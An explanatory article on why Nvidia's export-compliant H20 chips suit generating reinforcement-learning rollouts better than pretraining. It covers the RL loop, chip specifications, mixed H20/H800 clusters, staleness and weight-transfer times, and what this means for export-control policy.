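# Using newly delivered AI chips for reinforcement learning instead of pretraining

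## How do pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference use chips differently?

The United States has restricted exports of the fastest AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese laboratories have often had fewer than they wanted. Some slower chips stayed legal to sell for part of that time. The most important was Nvidia's H20, which moves data to and from its memory quickly but calculates slowly. A laboratory that receives a large batch of H20s can use them to train a new model from scratch. It can also train an existing model further, or run its existing models for longer on each problem, and either of these might produce useful results sooner.

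Suppose a laboratory has a finished base model, meaning one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training, and it receives 30,000 H20s. That number is hypothetical but plausible, since the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had over 1.3 million H20s on order in April 2025. What the laboratory can do with the chips this month depends on what pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference each require of a chip.

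### What each use produces

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, and it produces the base model. The model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely.

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from a pretrained model. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever scored well. This produces a new version of the same model, usually better at reasoning through problems or using tools.

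Inference means running a model to get output without changing its weights. Answering a user is inference, and so is most of the work in RL, because the model has to generate its attempts before they can be scored. A chip that is good at inference can therefore be useful for training.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek took its V4 models through all of these stages. DeepSeek pretrained a base model, used fine-tuning and RL to turn copies of it into specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of these specialists. Users can choose among three reasoning-effort settings to control how much inference the final model uses on a question.

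The split of chip time between stages varies widely. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports roughly 235,000 chip-hours for pretraining and 4,000 for all later stages, including fine-tuning, for a model with a training budget of about €500,000. By contrast, post-training Composer 1.5, a programming model from the US software company Cursor, took more computation than pretraining its base model, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*. The same source says Cursor scaled up RL twentyfold on the pretrained model it had used before.

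Laboratories also run many experiments, mostly smaller versions of the same kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in 2026 that final training runs used only a small share of research computing at OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Some of the chips in any delivery would probably go to experiments, which outsiders would not see for a while.

### One pass of the RL loop

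Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The laboratory sets up an environment, here a sandbox with the faulty program and a set of tests, and the model makes several separate attempts, or rollouts. The number of rollouts per question ranges from a few to hundreds (Patel and Kourabi, 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*). A rollout can have many turns. The model writes a fix, the sandbox runs it, and if the tests fail, the model reads the error messages and writes another fix. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, found that rollouts by the same model on the same task differed in length by a factor of ten.

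The next step is to score the attempts. For code, it is enough to run the tests and see whether they pass. For work with no simple check, such as an essay, DeepSeek has the model itself grade the attempts against written criteria.

The scored rollouts then go to the trainer, the group of chips that turns them into a weight update. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for its R1 model, compares each attempt with the others at the same task. If two of eight attempts pass and score 1, and the other six fail and score 0, the average is 0.25. The trainer adjusts the weights to make each success more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and each failure less likely, with a strength of 0.25. (The original algorithm also divides these differences by the spread of the scores, a step that Cursor leaves out.) If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the group contributes nothing to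 the update. Tasks therefore have to be hard for the model but within its reach, and extra chips don't help much if the laboratory has run out of such tasks.

Finally, the trainer sends the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, a step called weight synchronisation, and the loop starts again.

Real systems keep training while slow rollouts finish. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which the median rollout took about 12 minutes, but about one training step in five included a rollout of more than six hours. The trainer therefore kept going while slow rollouts were still running, and the average token it learned from was generated by weights five updates old. Engineers call this lag staleness and try to keep it small.

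A laboratory can generate rollouts and update weights on different chips, and it can use the generating chips for other work too. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single inference fleet that serves customers, runs evaluations and generates RL rollouts, with software that can start a new copy of a model in seconds. For a laboratory already running such a system, new chips mainly add capacity for familiar work.

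### Processing power, memory bandwidth and links

Three properties of a chip matter most here. Processing power is how many calculations it can do per second. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second it can read from its own memory. Link bandwidth is how fast it can exchange data with other chips.

The H800, for example, is an Nvidia chip of the same generation as the H20. Li and colleagues list it at 989 trillion operations per second, with 3.35 trillion bytes per second of memory bandwidth, so it can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

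Generating text takes far fewer operations per byte than that. To produce one token, the chip reads the weights that the model uses and does about two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. At two bytes per weight, this comes to one operation per byte read, so a chip working on a single rollout spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. Running many rollouts at once helps a lot, because one read of the weights then serves all of them. But each rollout also has its own stored record of the tokens so far, the key-value cache. The chip has to read this cache for every new token, and the cache grows as the rollout gets longer. Somala estimates in *Ban the H20* that a chip uses about 10% of its processing power when generating tokens, compared with 30 to 50% in training.

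In pretraining, the whole text exists in advance, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. Processing power is therefore usually the main limit on speed. Memory bandwidth still matters because the calculating units need a steady supply of data.

The links between chips matter because no single chip can hold a large model and everything needed to train it, or process the text in a reasonable time. Engineers split the model across chips and run many copies of it on different portions of the text. For each batch, every copy computes a gradient, which is the direction its portion of the text would move each weight. The copies have to combine their gradients before any of them takes the next step. For a training run like that of Meta's Llama, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the time between these exchanges at about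 six seconds.

One slow chip therefore holds up all the others, and one broken chip can stop the run. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) cites the training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Failures are more frequent in larger clusters. *MCCL* (2026) estimates that if each link between a chip and its network switch failed only once in five years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have its first failure in under half an hour.

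This is why laboratories pretrain on a tightly coupled cluster, which has thousands of near-identical chips in one place with fast links among them. The network is expensive. In the 504-chip cluster that *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes, each eight-chip server has eight network ports of 400 gigabits per second, as well as much faster links inside the server. A laboratory can't build an equivalent cluster by installing new chips wherever it has spare power.

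Pretraining can be adapted, to some extent, to slower links between chips. To comply with export rules, Nvidia cut the speed of the H800's links within a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains how DeepSeek gave up the way of splitting the model that relies most on these links during training. Avraham and colleagues pretrained a model of 8.6 billion weights over the internet, mostly on consumer chips. It took 40 days, at 63% of the efficiency of an ordinary cluster. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, and nobody has shown that the method works at that size.

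Low processing power is harder to design around. The H20 has about a seventh of the H800's processing power but somewhat more memory bandwidth, so it is much less suited to pretraining but still well suited to generating rollouts.

### Two claims that can come apart

IFP argued in 2025 that the pending H20 order would "dramatically increase" Chinese firms' ability to develop frontier models, because labs now use inference chips to generate training data, run RL and get better answers from finished models. The evidence differs for the two claims in this argument.

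- The timing claim: a laboratory with a usable base model can put new chips to productive work sooner through RL and heavier inference than through a new pretraining run.
- The capability claim: this work makes the laboratory's models better at tasks, by enough to notice, than they would have been without the chips.

How soon new chips can be used for RL is a separate question from how much the extra RL helps. The chips might be in use within a week but achieve little, because the laboratory lacks suitable tasks or its trainer can't keep up with the extra rollouts. It's also possible that more RL would work very well but the chips are stuck in a warehouse until there is electricity to run them, in which case pretraining could have started almost as soon.

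The timing claim rests mostly on the fact that inference doesn't need all its chips connected in one cluster. Patel and Kourabi point out that the chips generating rollouts don't have to be in the same place as the trainer. Somala writes that many supposed clusters of 10,000 chips in China were really collections of separate machines, which were poor for pretraining but usable for inference. A new pretraining run can't start until its cluster is ready, and it then takes weeks or months of computation, after which the laboratory still has to do RL on the resulting model.

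Post-training appears able to keep improving a model's capability without a new base model. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains came from post-training and more RL. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows the score on Cursor's own programming benchmark rising from 36.0 to 61.3, but Cursor did further pretraining on code before the RL, so not all of the gain can be attributed to RL.

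Evidence also suggests that the starting model limits what RL can do. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between pretraining and RL. When the total was small, nearly all of it belonged in pretraining. As the total grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for a model of 20 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The laboratory with the H20s doesn't face this choice, because it has already trained its base model and the new chips are bad at pretraining another. But the result suggests that the same delivery would be more useful to a laboratory with a strong base model than to one with a weak one.

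If both claims hold, a delivery of chips could improve models much sooner than it would through pretraining. Chips used for pretraining have no visible effect until a new model is ready, probably many months later. RL can continue on a model that is already public, as Patel and Kourabi note DeepSeek did with R1, and the laboratory can release an improved version at any time. Extra inference can improve answers as soon as the chips are running. A government deciding whether to license a sale would then have much less time between the delivery and its effects. The size of those effects would depend partly on the chips the laboratories already own, and IFP estimated that the 2025 order would more than double China's stock of H20s.

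### How inference became part of building models

These differences mattered little before late 2024. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord calls 2018 to 2023 the era of scaling up pretraining. He attributes much of OpenAI's progress between GPT-1 and GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining.

The US chip rules date from that era. In October 2023 BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, stopped using link speed to decide which chips to restrict. It kept a threshold for processing performance and added one for performance density, roughly processing performance per unit of chip area. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also lists whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres, but does not list memory bandwidth. Export Compliance Daily quoted the bureau as saying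 it aimed to catch chips "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. In the announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, it wrote that o1 kept improving with more RL and more time to think, and that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on pretraining. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. In 2025, Epoch AI calculated that if the computation used for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would match the computation used in the largest training runs within about a year.

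By the spring of 2025, Somala and IFP were both arguing that the export controls were out of date. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under the limits on processing power, but its memory bandwidth is 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.4 for the H100, which the rules barred.

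## Why does an H20 suit generating rollouts better than training on them?

Nvidia cut link speed on the H800 and processing power on the H20. The figures in the first five rows below come from *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), and the last row is processing power divided by memory bandwidth.

| | H20 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing power (trillion operations per second) | 148 | 989.5 |
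| Memory capacity | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Link speed within a server | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Relative cost | 1.00 | 2.85 |
| Operations possible per byte read | 37 | 295 |

A job that needs fewer operations per byte than the figure in the last row leaves some of the chip's processing power idle, so the H20's lower processing power slows the job very little. When a job needs more operations per byte, the calculating units limit its speed, and the H20 is nearly seven times slower.

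### Counting operations per byte

With two-byte weights, generating a token for a single rollout takes about one operation per byte of weights read. With 37 rollouts in progress, the chip uses each weight it reads for all of them and does 37 operations per byte, which is the H20's limit. An H800 would need 295 rollouts to be fully busy. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (StepFun, 2025) puts the ratios for one-byte weights at 74 and 591 operations per byte. The batch sizes stay the same because each byte read then supports twice as many operations.

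Each rollout has its own key-value cache, which the chip must read along with the model's weights, and the caches soon fill the memory as rollouts are added. If the chip had to read only the weights, an H800 could generate 295 rollouts at once and produce almost seven times as many tokens per second as an H20.

A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at two bytes per weight. If 60 rollouts are in progress and each has a 1 GB cache (roughly 17,000 tokens for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B), the chip has to read 74 GB and do about 840 billion operations to write the next token of every rollout. The table compares this with 256 short rollouts, each with a 0.1 GB cache, and with training on 8,000 tokens. The times assume that the chips reach their peak speeds.

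| | H20 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 long rollouts, one token each: reading | 18.5 ms | 22.1 ms |
| 60 long rollouts, one token each: calculating | 5.7 ms | 0.8 ms |
| 256 short rollouts, one token each: reading | 9.9 ms | 11.8 ms |
| 256 short rollouts, one token each: calculating | 24.2 ms | 3.6 ms |
| Training on 8,000 tokens: calculating | 2,270 ms | 340 ms |

A chip reads data and calculates at the same time, so its speed depends on whichever takes longer. With 60 long rollouts, reading takes longer, and the H20 is 19% faster than the H800. Attention, the step in which the model uses its cache, adds about 3 ms of calculation on the H20, but this doesn't slow it down because reading still takes longer. With 256 short rollouts, calculation takes longer on the H20, and it needs twice as much time as the H800. The H20 is still better value if an H800 costs 2.85 times as much.

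As in pretraining, the trainer handles thousands of tokens for each read of the weights. It also does about six operations per weight for each token, two to run the model and four to work out how the weight should change. Reading the weights once takes only about 4 ms on either chip, while the calculation takes hundreds or thousands of milliseconds, so the H20's extra bandwidth makes almost no difference.

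### Three ways to spend the same money

This suggests using different chips for generating rollouts and for training. *StreamRL* (2025) argued for this, and Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) then tested it on H20s and H800s in *AREAL-HEX*. They ran RL on math problems with models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights, using three sets of chips: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and 24 of each. Each set costs between $163 and $171 an hour to rent at the paper's prices of $5.28 for an H800 and $1.85 for an H20.

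Averaged over the three models, H20s were 2.72 times cheaper than H800s per generated token, and H800s were 3.12 times cheaper per trained token. The ratios barely changed with model size.

Rental prices vary a lot, however. StepFun assumes $2.00 for an H800 and $0.80 for an H20. Speed per chip is more useful for judging what a delivery is worth, and it follows from the price of a chip and its cost per token:

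- Generation: (1.85 ÷ 5.28) × 2.72 = 0.95
- Training: (1.85 ÷ 5.28) ÷ 3.12 = 0.11

An H20 generates about 95% as fast as an H800 but trains only about 11% as fast. The specifications predict more for both, 119% for generation and 15% for training. Yan and colleagues report that large numbers of H20s work together inefficiently in training. The reason for the shortfall in generation is less clear. It may be that the H20 is relatively slow when it has many short rollouts, and all rollouts start short. There is also some doubt about the H800s' specifications, which Yan and colleagues list as 756 trillion operations and 2 TB per second, well below the figures in *ROLLART*. If those lower figures are right, the H20s fell even further short of what their bandwidth predicts.

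The costs for the 7-billion-weight model show how much a mix of chips could save. Yan and colleagues label these costs as dollars per token, but that can't be right, because it would mean an H800 takes nearly eight seconds to generate each token. The ratios are still usable, so the table gives the costs in relative units.

| | Generating a token | Training on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800s only | 11.4 | 3.05 | 14.45 |
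| H20s only | 4.15 | 9.51 | 13.66 |
| H20s generate, H800s train | 4.15 | 3.05 | 7.20 |

On these figures, an all-H20 run costs about the same per token as an all-H800 run, and a well-balanced mix costs half as much.

At equal budgets, the complete system of H20s and H800s was 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as H800s alone, instead of twice as fast. Part of the shortfall came from sending new weights between the two kinds of chip, which took 13.5% of the time.

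H20s alone did much worse in the same tests. The mix was 2.29 to 2.76 times as fast as H20s alone, so H20s alone were only about half to two-thirds as fast as H800s for the same money. The trainer is the likely cause. By the per-token figures, about 61 of 88 H20s would be needed for training, where Yan and colleagues found that H20s scale badly. I would therefore treat the "H20s only" row as optimistic.

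In the comparison that is probably most informative about export licences, Yan and colleagues matched the throughput of 24 H800s with a mixed cluster of 32 chips, at $86.64 an hour instead of $126.72. At their prices, the mixed cluster must have had 8 H800s and 24 H20s, so 24 H20s replaced 16 H800s.

### Adding H20s to 1,000 H800s

Suppose a laboratory already has 1,000 H800s and does RL on the same 7-billion-weight model. Generating a token takes 3.7 times as much H800 time as training on it, so the laboratory has to use about 789 chips for generation and 211 for training. If H20s take over all the generation, the 789 H800s can switch to training. RL throughput rises to at most 1,000 ÷ 211, or about 4.7, times its original level.

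Keeping that trainer supplied with rollouts takes about 3,900 H20s. Up to that point, throughput rises roughly linearly with the number of H20s, and the first 1,000 nearly double it. Beyond that point, the trainer limits throughput, and more H20s help only if they also do some of the training, which they do slowly.

The previous section's laboratory, with 30,000 H20s, would need about 7,700 H800s to train on everything its H20s could generate. With only 1,000 H800s, it would have about 26,000 H20s left over for serving users, experiments, or separate RL runs. If it had no H800s, the per-token figures imply that its H20s could do as much RL as 11,000 H800s. The measured results for H20s alone suggest the equivalent of 5,000 to 7,000 H800s, though extrapolating from 88 chips to 30,000 is a stretch.

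The 4.7 figure depends heavily on how much of the original work was training. *OrchestrRL* (2026) describes a run with a 14-billion-weight model on 72 H800s, 32 for training and 40 for generation. Moving all of that generation elsewhere would free those 40 chips for training and raise throughput by at most 2.25 times.

Yan and colleagues also tested small models that fit on a single chip, using short tasks in which the model answers a mathematics problem without a long series of tool calls. Frontier laboratories train much larger models on much longer tasks, and both differences affect how useful an H20 is.

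### Larger models

Most of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses eight of them, plus a shared one, for each token. Different rollouts need different experts, so a chip has to run many more rollouts at once before enough of them share each read of an expert's weights. By StepFun's formula, an H20 needs a batch of about 1,050 tokens to use all its processing power on these layers, and an H800 needs about 8,400. Batches as large as the H800 needs are hard to assemble, which favours the H20.

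A model's attention design can reverse the H20's advantage in generating rollouts. Qwen3 models use grouped-query attention, in which several parts of the model share each cached record. This takes about 32 operations per byte of cache. DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the cache but takes about 512 operations per byte. With one-byte numbers, an H800 can do 591 operations per byte read from memory, while an H20 can do only 74. DeepSeek-V3's attention therefore fits the H800 well but is limited by the H20's computing speed.

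StepFun estimated the cost of generating a million tokens with about 8,000 tokens of context, assuming every chip runs at its peak. Qwen3's 235-billion-weight model costs $0.075 on H20s and $0.143 on H800s, while DeepSeek-V3 costs $0.164 on H20s and $0.068 on H800s. Once the difference in chip prices is removed, these estimates imply that one H20 generates about three-quarters as fast as one H800 with the Qwen model, but a sixth as fast with DeepSeek-V3.

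Measurements of the attention step alone are consistent with this. *GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026) compared an H800 with an H20-3e, a variant of the H20 with 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth. The H800 was 5.5 times as fast as the H20-3e with DeepSeek's kind of attention, but the H20-3e was 1.35 times as fast as the H800 with grouped-query attention.

A laboratory can adapt its model to the H20 to some extent. Meng and Pan designed a form of attention that can run as either a grouped or a compressed version with the same weights, and converted DeepSeek-V3.1-Base to it without further training. On eight H20-3e chips, the grouped version generated 22 to 35% more tokens per second than the compressed version, and 50% more when they used the memory it saved for a larger batch. The converted model's average score on eight benchmarks hardly changed, from 77.84% to 77.79%. But its perplexity,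 a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 3.21 to 6.05, so the conversion did some damage. A laboratory that expects to rely on H20s would do better to choose a suitable design before pretraining.

### Longer agent tasks

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip reads the input, and in decode, it writes the output one token at a time. Everything above about generation concerns decode. Because the input already exists, processing power sets the speed of prefill, as it does in training.

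A rollout on a mathematics problem spends nearly all its time on decode, so prefill hardly matters. Suppose the 7-billion-weight model reads a 200-token question and writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning, with 60 rollouts sharing the chip as before. Each rollout then uses about 2.5 seconds of the chip's time on an H20 and 2.9 seconds on an H800.

Now suppose the model is an agent fixing a bug. It runs a command, gets back 4,000 tokens of error messages and code, and writes 50 tokens to call the next tool. Reading the new text (prefill) takes 0.38 seconds on the H20 and 0.06 seconds on the H800, while the turn's share of decode time is under 0.02 seconds on either chip. A task with 50 such turns is therefore mostly prefill, and the H800 gets through each turn about five times as fast.

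Chips can avoid rereading earlier turns if they keep the cache, but they don't always have enough memory. Weight updates add more prefill. In Gao and colleagues' system, the chips rebuild the cache of every unfinished rollout after each update, because the old weights produced the old cache.

Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same in total, using a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights. On mathematics tasks with fewer than five turns, the H20s took 49% to 79% as long as the H800s to generate rollouts. On FrozenLake, a game in which the model crosses a grid over 20 to 100 turns, the H800s were faster, taking as little as 53% as long as the H20s.

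There were three H20s for every H800, so each H20 was 42 to 68% as fast as an H800 on mathematics and as little as 18% as fast on the game. Both results are well below the 95% from Yan and colleagues. At these speeds, the laboratory with 1,000 H800s would need 5,500 to 8,900 H20s to reach its ceiling on mathematics, instead of 3,900. For tasks like the game, it might need about 21,000.

Gao and colleagues also ran a larger test on a mixture of tasks, with training always on 32 H800s. They compared three groups of chips for generating rollouts, again at about equal cost: 72 H800s, 208 H20s, and 64 H800s with 24 H20s. The H20s alone were slowest. The mixed group completed training steps 1.30 to 1.68 times as fast as the H20s and 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as the H800s. On this workload, an H20 was therefore worth at most about a third of an H800 for generation, which is still much more than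 the ninth it is worth for training.

Gao and colleagues built the *ROLLART* system around these differences. The user labels each type of task with the chip that suits it. H800s do the training and generate rollouts for tasks with many turns, H20s generate the rest, ordinary processors run the environments, and an on-demand cloud service scores the results. Each rollout moves through these stages independently, so a slow one doesn't hold up the others. The system discards any rollout that began more than one weight update ago. Loosening this limit made steps up to 1.22 times as fast, but with a limit of two updates, the model progressed more slowly towards a target score later in the run.

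The system processed 1.22 to 1.36 times as many tokens per second on 96 H800s and 32 H20s as the best competing method did on 128 H800s, at about 83% of the cost. Some of that gain came from the software rather than the choice of chips.

A laboratory can also split a single rollout, using H800s for the prefill and H20s for the decode. Gao and colleagues tried this on software-engineering tasks. It made rollouts 1.11 to 1.21 times as fast for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, but only 1.03 to 1.05 times as fast for a conventional model of similar size. A laboratory with a few H800s could use them this way to speed up agent rollouts on its H20s, but the gain so far is modest.

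Alibaba has used the system at a much larger scale. It trained a mixture-of-experts model with hundreds of billions of weights for Qoder, its programming product, in one run of about a week on more than 3,000 chips. The tasks were in mathematics and software engineering and averaged from 1 to 48 turns. Five chips generated rollouts for every one that trained, and the trainer still spent up to 62% of an iteration waiting for enough rollouts. Gao and colleagues do not name the chips, so the run is evidence for separating generation from training at this scale but is little evidence about H20s in particular. It suggests that a large laboratory can be short of generation capacity even when most of its chips are generating rollouts.

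### Other weak chips

The H20 has unusually high memory bandwidth for its processing power, but other chips that are poor for training can also generate rollouts. Li and colleagues kept training on H800s and generated rollouts on a mixture of H800s and two weaker types of chip. The BI-V150, from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX, has about a tenth of the H800's processing power and a quarter of its memory bandwidth. Huawei's A910X has about a third of the processing power and 58% of the bandwidth. Li and colleagues list hourly costs of $0.22 for the BI-V150, $0.67 for the A910X and $2.00 for the H800. At those prices, the two weaker chips offer slightly less processing power per dollar than the H800, but about twice as much bandwidth.

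The CadenceRL system moves unfinished rollouts between chips. When a chip's memory is nearly full, the system removes the longest rollout and fills the space with shorter ones, so each read of the weights still serves many rollouts. The long rollout waits until another chip has room. Once the limit on staleness stops new rollouts from starting, the system moves the remaining long ones to the H800s, which suit them best. A long rollout spends some time waiting but can still finish sooner, because it shares a chip's bandwidth with fewer others while it runs.

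CadenceRL generated up to 48% more tokens per second than the strongest existing method and cut the 95th-percentile completion time for rollouts by up to 64%. These gains came from better scheduling, so the comparison between groups of chips is more informative about the hardware. A group of 16 A910Xs and 16 BI-V150s, with no H800s, generated the most tokens per dollar. Adding H800s increased the total speed and shortened the longest waits, but each token cost more.

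These tests used a model of 8 billion weights, and Li and colleagues gave the trainer spare capacity so that generation was always the bottleneck. A laboratory with a small trainer would gain less. *HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon Web Services and ETH Zürich, provides some independent support from outside China. It also describes generation as limited by memory and training as limited by calculation. Its software for planning RL across mixed chips and networks achieved 3.17 times the throughput of existing systems on average.

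In the CadenceRL tests, each type of chip was in its own cluster, and the connection between clusters carried 20 gigabits per second, a tenth of the speed of a single network port within a cluster.

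## Can new chips join a reinforcement-learning run from outside a tightly coupled cluster?

A 20-gigabit link was fast enough for CadenceRL, though it would be far too slow for pretraining a large model across two clusters. Rollout chips exchange much less data with the trainer than pretraining clusters exchange with each other, and they do it less often. A laboratory can therefore install new chips in a different building or city from its trainer and still use them for RL. How well this works depends on how long new weights take to arrive and how much staleness training can tolerate.

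### What crosses the network

In ordinary pretraining, each copy of a model with a trillion weights produces a trillion gradient values per step, or 2 TB at two bytes per value. Sending 2 TB over a link of 200 gigabits per second takes 80 seconds. With six seconds of calculation per step, as in the Llama example, the chips would be idle more than 90% of the time.

In RL, the main traffic is the new weights, which the trainer sends to the rollout chips after an update. At one byte per weight, this is 1 TB, which takes 40 seconds over the same link. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ByteDance and the University of Wisconsin, puts the time between updates at a few minutes to tens of minutes. If updates are ten minutes apart, the transfer takes less than 7% of that time.

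Compressing the weights further would save time but is risky. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) compared compressed versions of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model with the original. An 8-bit version made almost the same predictions. A common 4-bit method changed the model's choice of next token 42.8% of the time, so the trainer would be learning from the outputs of a noticeably different model.

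The rollout chips send back text, which is tiny by comparison. In the *ROLLART* tests, the largest record sent for scoring was 5.2 MB. Four thousand such records would cross a 200-gigabit link in under a second. Agent tasks also need many small exchanges between the model and its environment, sometimes thousands per rollout, so a reliable connection matters more than a fast one. These exchanges added 0.02 seconds each on average and 1.4 seconds at worst.

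### Synchronous and asynchronous training

In the simplest form of RL, the same chips generate a batch of rollouts and then train on it. According to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this setup leaves chips idle, makes them switch repeatedly between two kinds of work, and prevents engineers from splitting the model in the way that suits each kind best.

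Using separate chips for the two jobs solves only part of this. In synchronous RL, the rollout chips generate a whole batch with fixed weights, then wait for the trainer's updated weights before starting the next batch. Each set of chips spends much of its time waiting for the other.

*RolloutPipe* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 96 questions and eight rollouts per question. All eight rollouts for one question were ready after 200 seconds, but the trainer received nothing until the last question was finished at 400 seconds. Across the paper's tests of waiting for every question to finish, the trainer was idle 47 to 52% of the time.

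Some of that waiting is avoidable even in synchronous RL. With GRPO, the trainer needs all eight rollouts for a question before it can use any of them, but it doesn't need to wait for the rollouts for the other 95 questions. Chen and colleagues sent each question's rollouts to the trainer as soon as all eight were complete, and had the rollout chips work on a few questions at a time so that the first ones finished sooner. This shortened each round by 31 to 42% with a model of 1.7 billion weights. The rollout chips still had to wait for new weights at the end of the round.

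Asynchronous RL removes most of the remaining waiting by letting both sides work at once. In *ROLLART*, one cycle goes as follows:

1. The system waits until it has enough scored rollouts for a training batch.
2. It stops the rollout chips from accepting new requests but keeps their unfinished rollouts.
3. The rollout chips load the latest weights.
4. They rebuild the key-value cache of each unfinished rollout, then carry on from where it stopped.
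5. Meanwhile, the trainer uses the batch to compute the next update.

A rollout can therefore start with tokens from one version of the model and end with tokens from another. *PipelineRL* (2025) traces the question of whether to change weights during a rollout back to RL for video games, where IMPALA, a 2018 system, kept the weights fixed for a whole game, while SeedRL changed them partway through. PipelineRL also changes the weights partway through a rollout. It saves time by keeping the existing cache instead of rebuilding it, so the new weights continue from a cache that older weights produced.

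### How much staleness is too much?

The usual RL methods assume that the model being trained also generated the rollouts. If an older version generated them, the trainer can correct for the difference with importance sampling. For example, if the older version gave a token a probability of 10% and the current version gives it 30%, the current model would choose that token three times as often, so the trainer multiplies the token's effect on the update by three.

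With fresh rollouts, nearly all these ratios are close to one. As rollouts get older, the ratios spread out, and a few tokens can dominate an update. A bad update also affects the next rollouts, because the damaged model generates them. Most algorithms limit the ratios to prevent this, but then the correction is incomplete and some of the data has little or no effect. The correction also can't supply rollouts that the current model would have produced but the old one didn't.

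Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested how far ahead of the rollout chips the trainer could safely get. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, typically using 64 chips to generate rollouts and 16 to train. Letting the trainer get up to four or eight updates ahead worked equally well, and the researchers chose eight. This continuous method needed less computation to approach its best score than an older method, in which the trainer makes several updates from one large batch of rollouts, mainly because the trainer spent less time idle.

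The one-update limit in *ROLLART* can't be compared directly with Khatri and colleagues' much larger limit, because the two systems count updates differently. Khatri and colleagues limited how many updates the trainer could get ahead of the generators, whereas *ROLLART* counts from when a rollout started, even if its last tokens are recent. How far each update moves the model also depends on the learning rate and batch size. A laboratory probably has to find the right limit for its own tasks.

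For chips outside the cluster, the extra staleness, measured in updates, is roughly the transfer time divided by the time between updates. In the trillion-weight example, a 40-second transfer with ten minutes between updates adds less than a tenth of an update. Over a link of 1 gigabit per second, the transfer would take 2.2 hours and add 13 updates, which is beyond all the limits above. The link would have to sustain about 13 gigabits per second to keep the extra staleness to one update.

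A new type of chip can also cause a mismatch unrelated to age. Khatri and colleagues point out that rollout and training software calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights, and that RL is very sensitive to this difference. When they calculated the model's last layer more precisely, the estimated ceiling on its pass rate rose from 52% to 61%. A laboratory that adds H20s to a run on H800s would have to check that the probabilities from the two chips agree closely enough.

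### How long do weight updates take?

Actual transfers are slower than the rated speeds suggest. Gao and colleagues measured the time to send Qwen3 models from a training cluster to a rollout cluster over two kinds of network:

| Model | Size | Ethernet, 200 Gbps | InfiniBand, 400 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 15.3 GB | 6.9 s | 5.5 s |
| 14 billion weights | 27.5 GB | 14.4 s | 5.8 s |
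| 32 billion weights | 61.0 GB | 29.6 s | 9.4 s |

The Ethernet link would transfer the largest model in 2.4 seconds at its rated speed, so the measured transfer took 12 times as long. A trillion-weight model would take about eight minutes at the measured rate, compared with 40 seconds at the rated speed. Large laboratories can shorten this by sending different parts of the model over several links at once.

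Sending the weights to every rollout chip takes even longer. For the 32-billion-weight model, it would have stopped rollouts for 157 seconds per update if the chips had to wait for the whole transfer. *ROLLART* avoids most of this delay by sending the weights across the slow link once, to ordinary computer memory that the rollout chips can reach over a fast network. The chips keep generating until the weights have arrived there, then fetch them. This reduced the wait to 9.6 seconds.

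The system that Yan and colleagues tested pauses both training and generation for each weight update. Synchronising weights over a link of 12 gigabits per second took 13.5% of the time in their mixed cluster, compared with 1.9% on H800s alone. For the 14-billion-weight model, each update took 113 seconds instead of 26.

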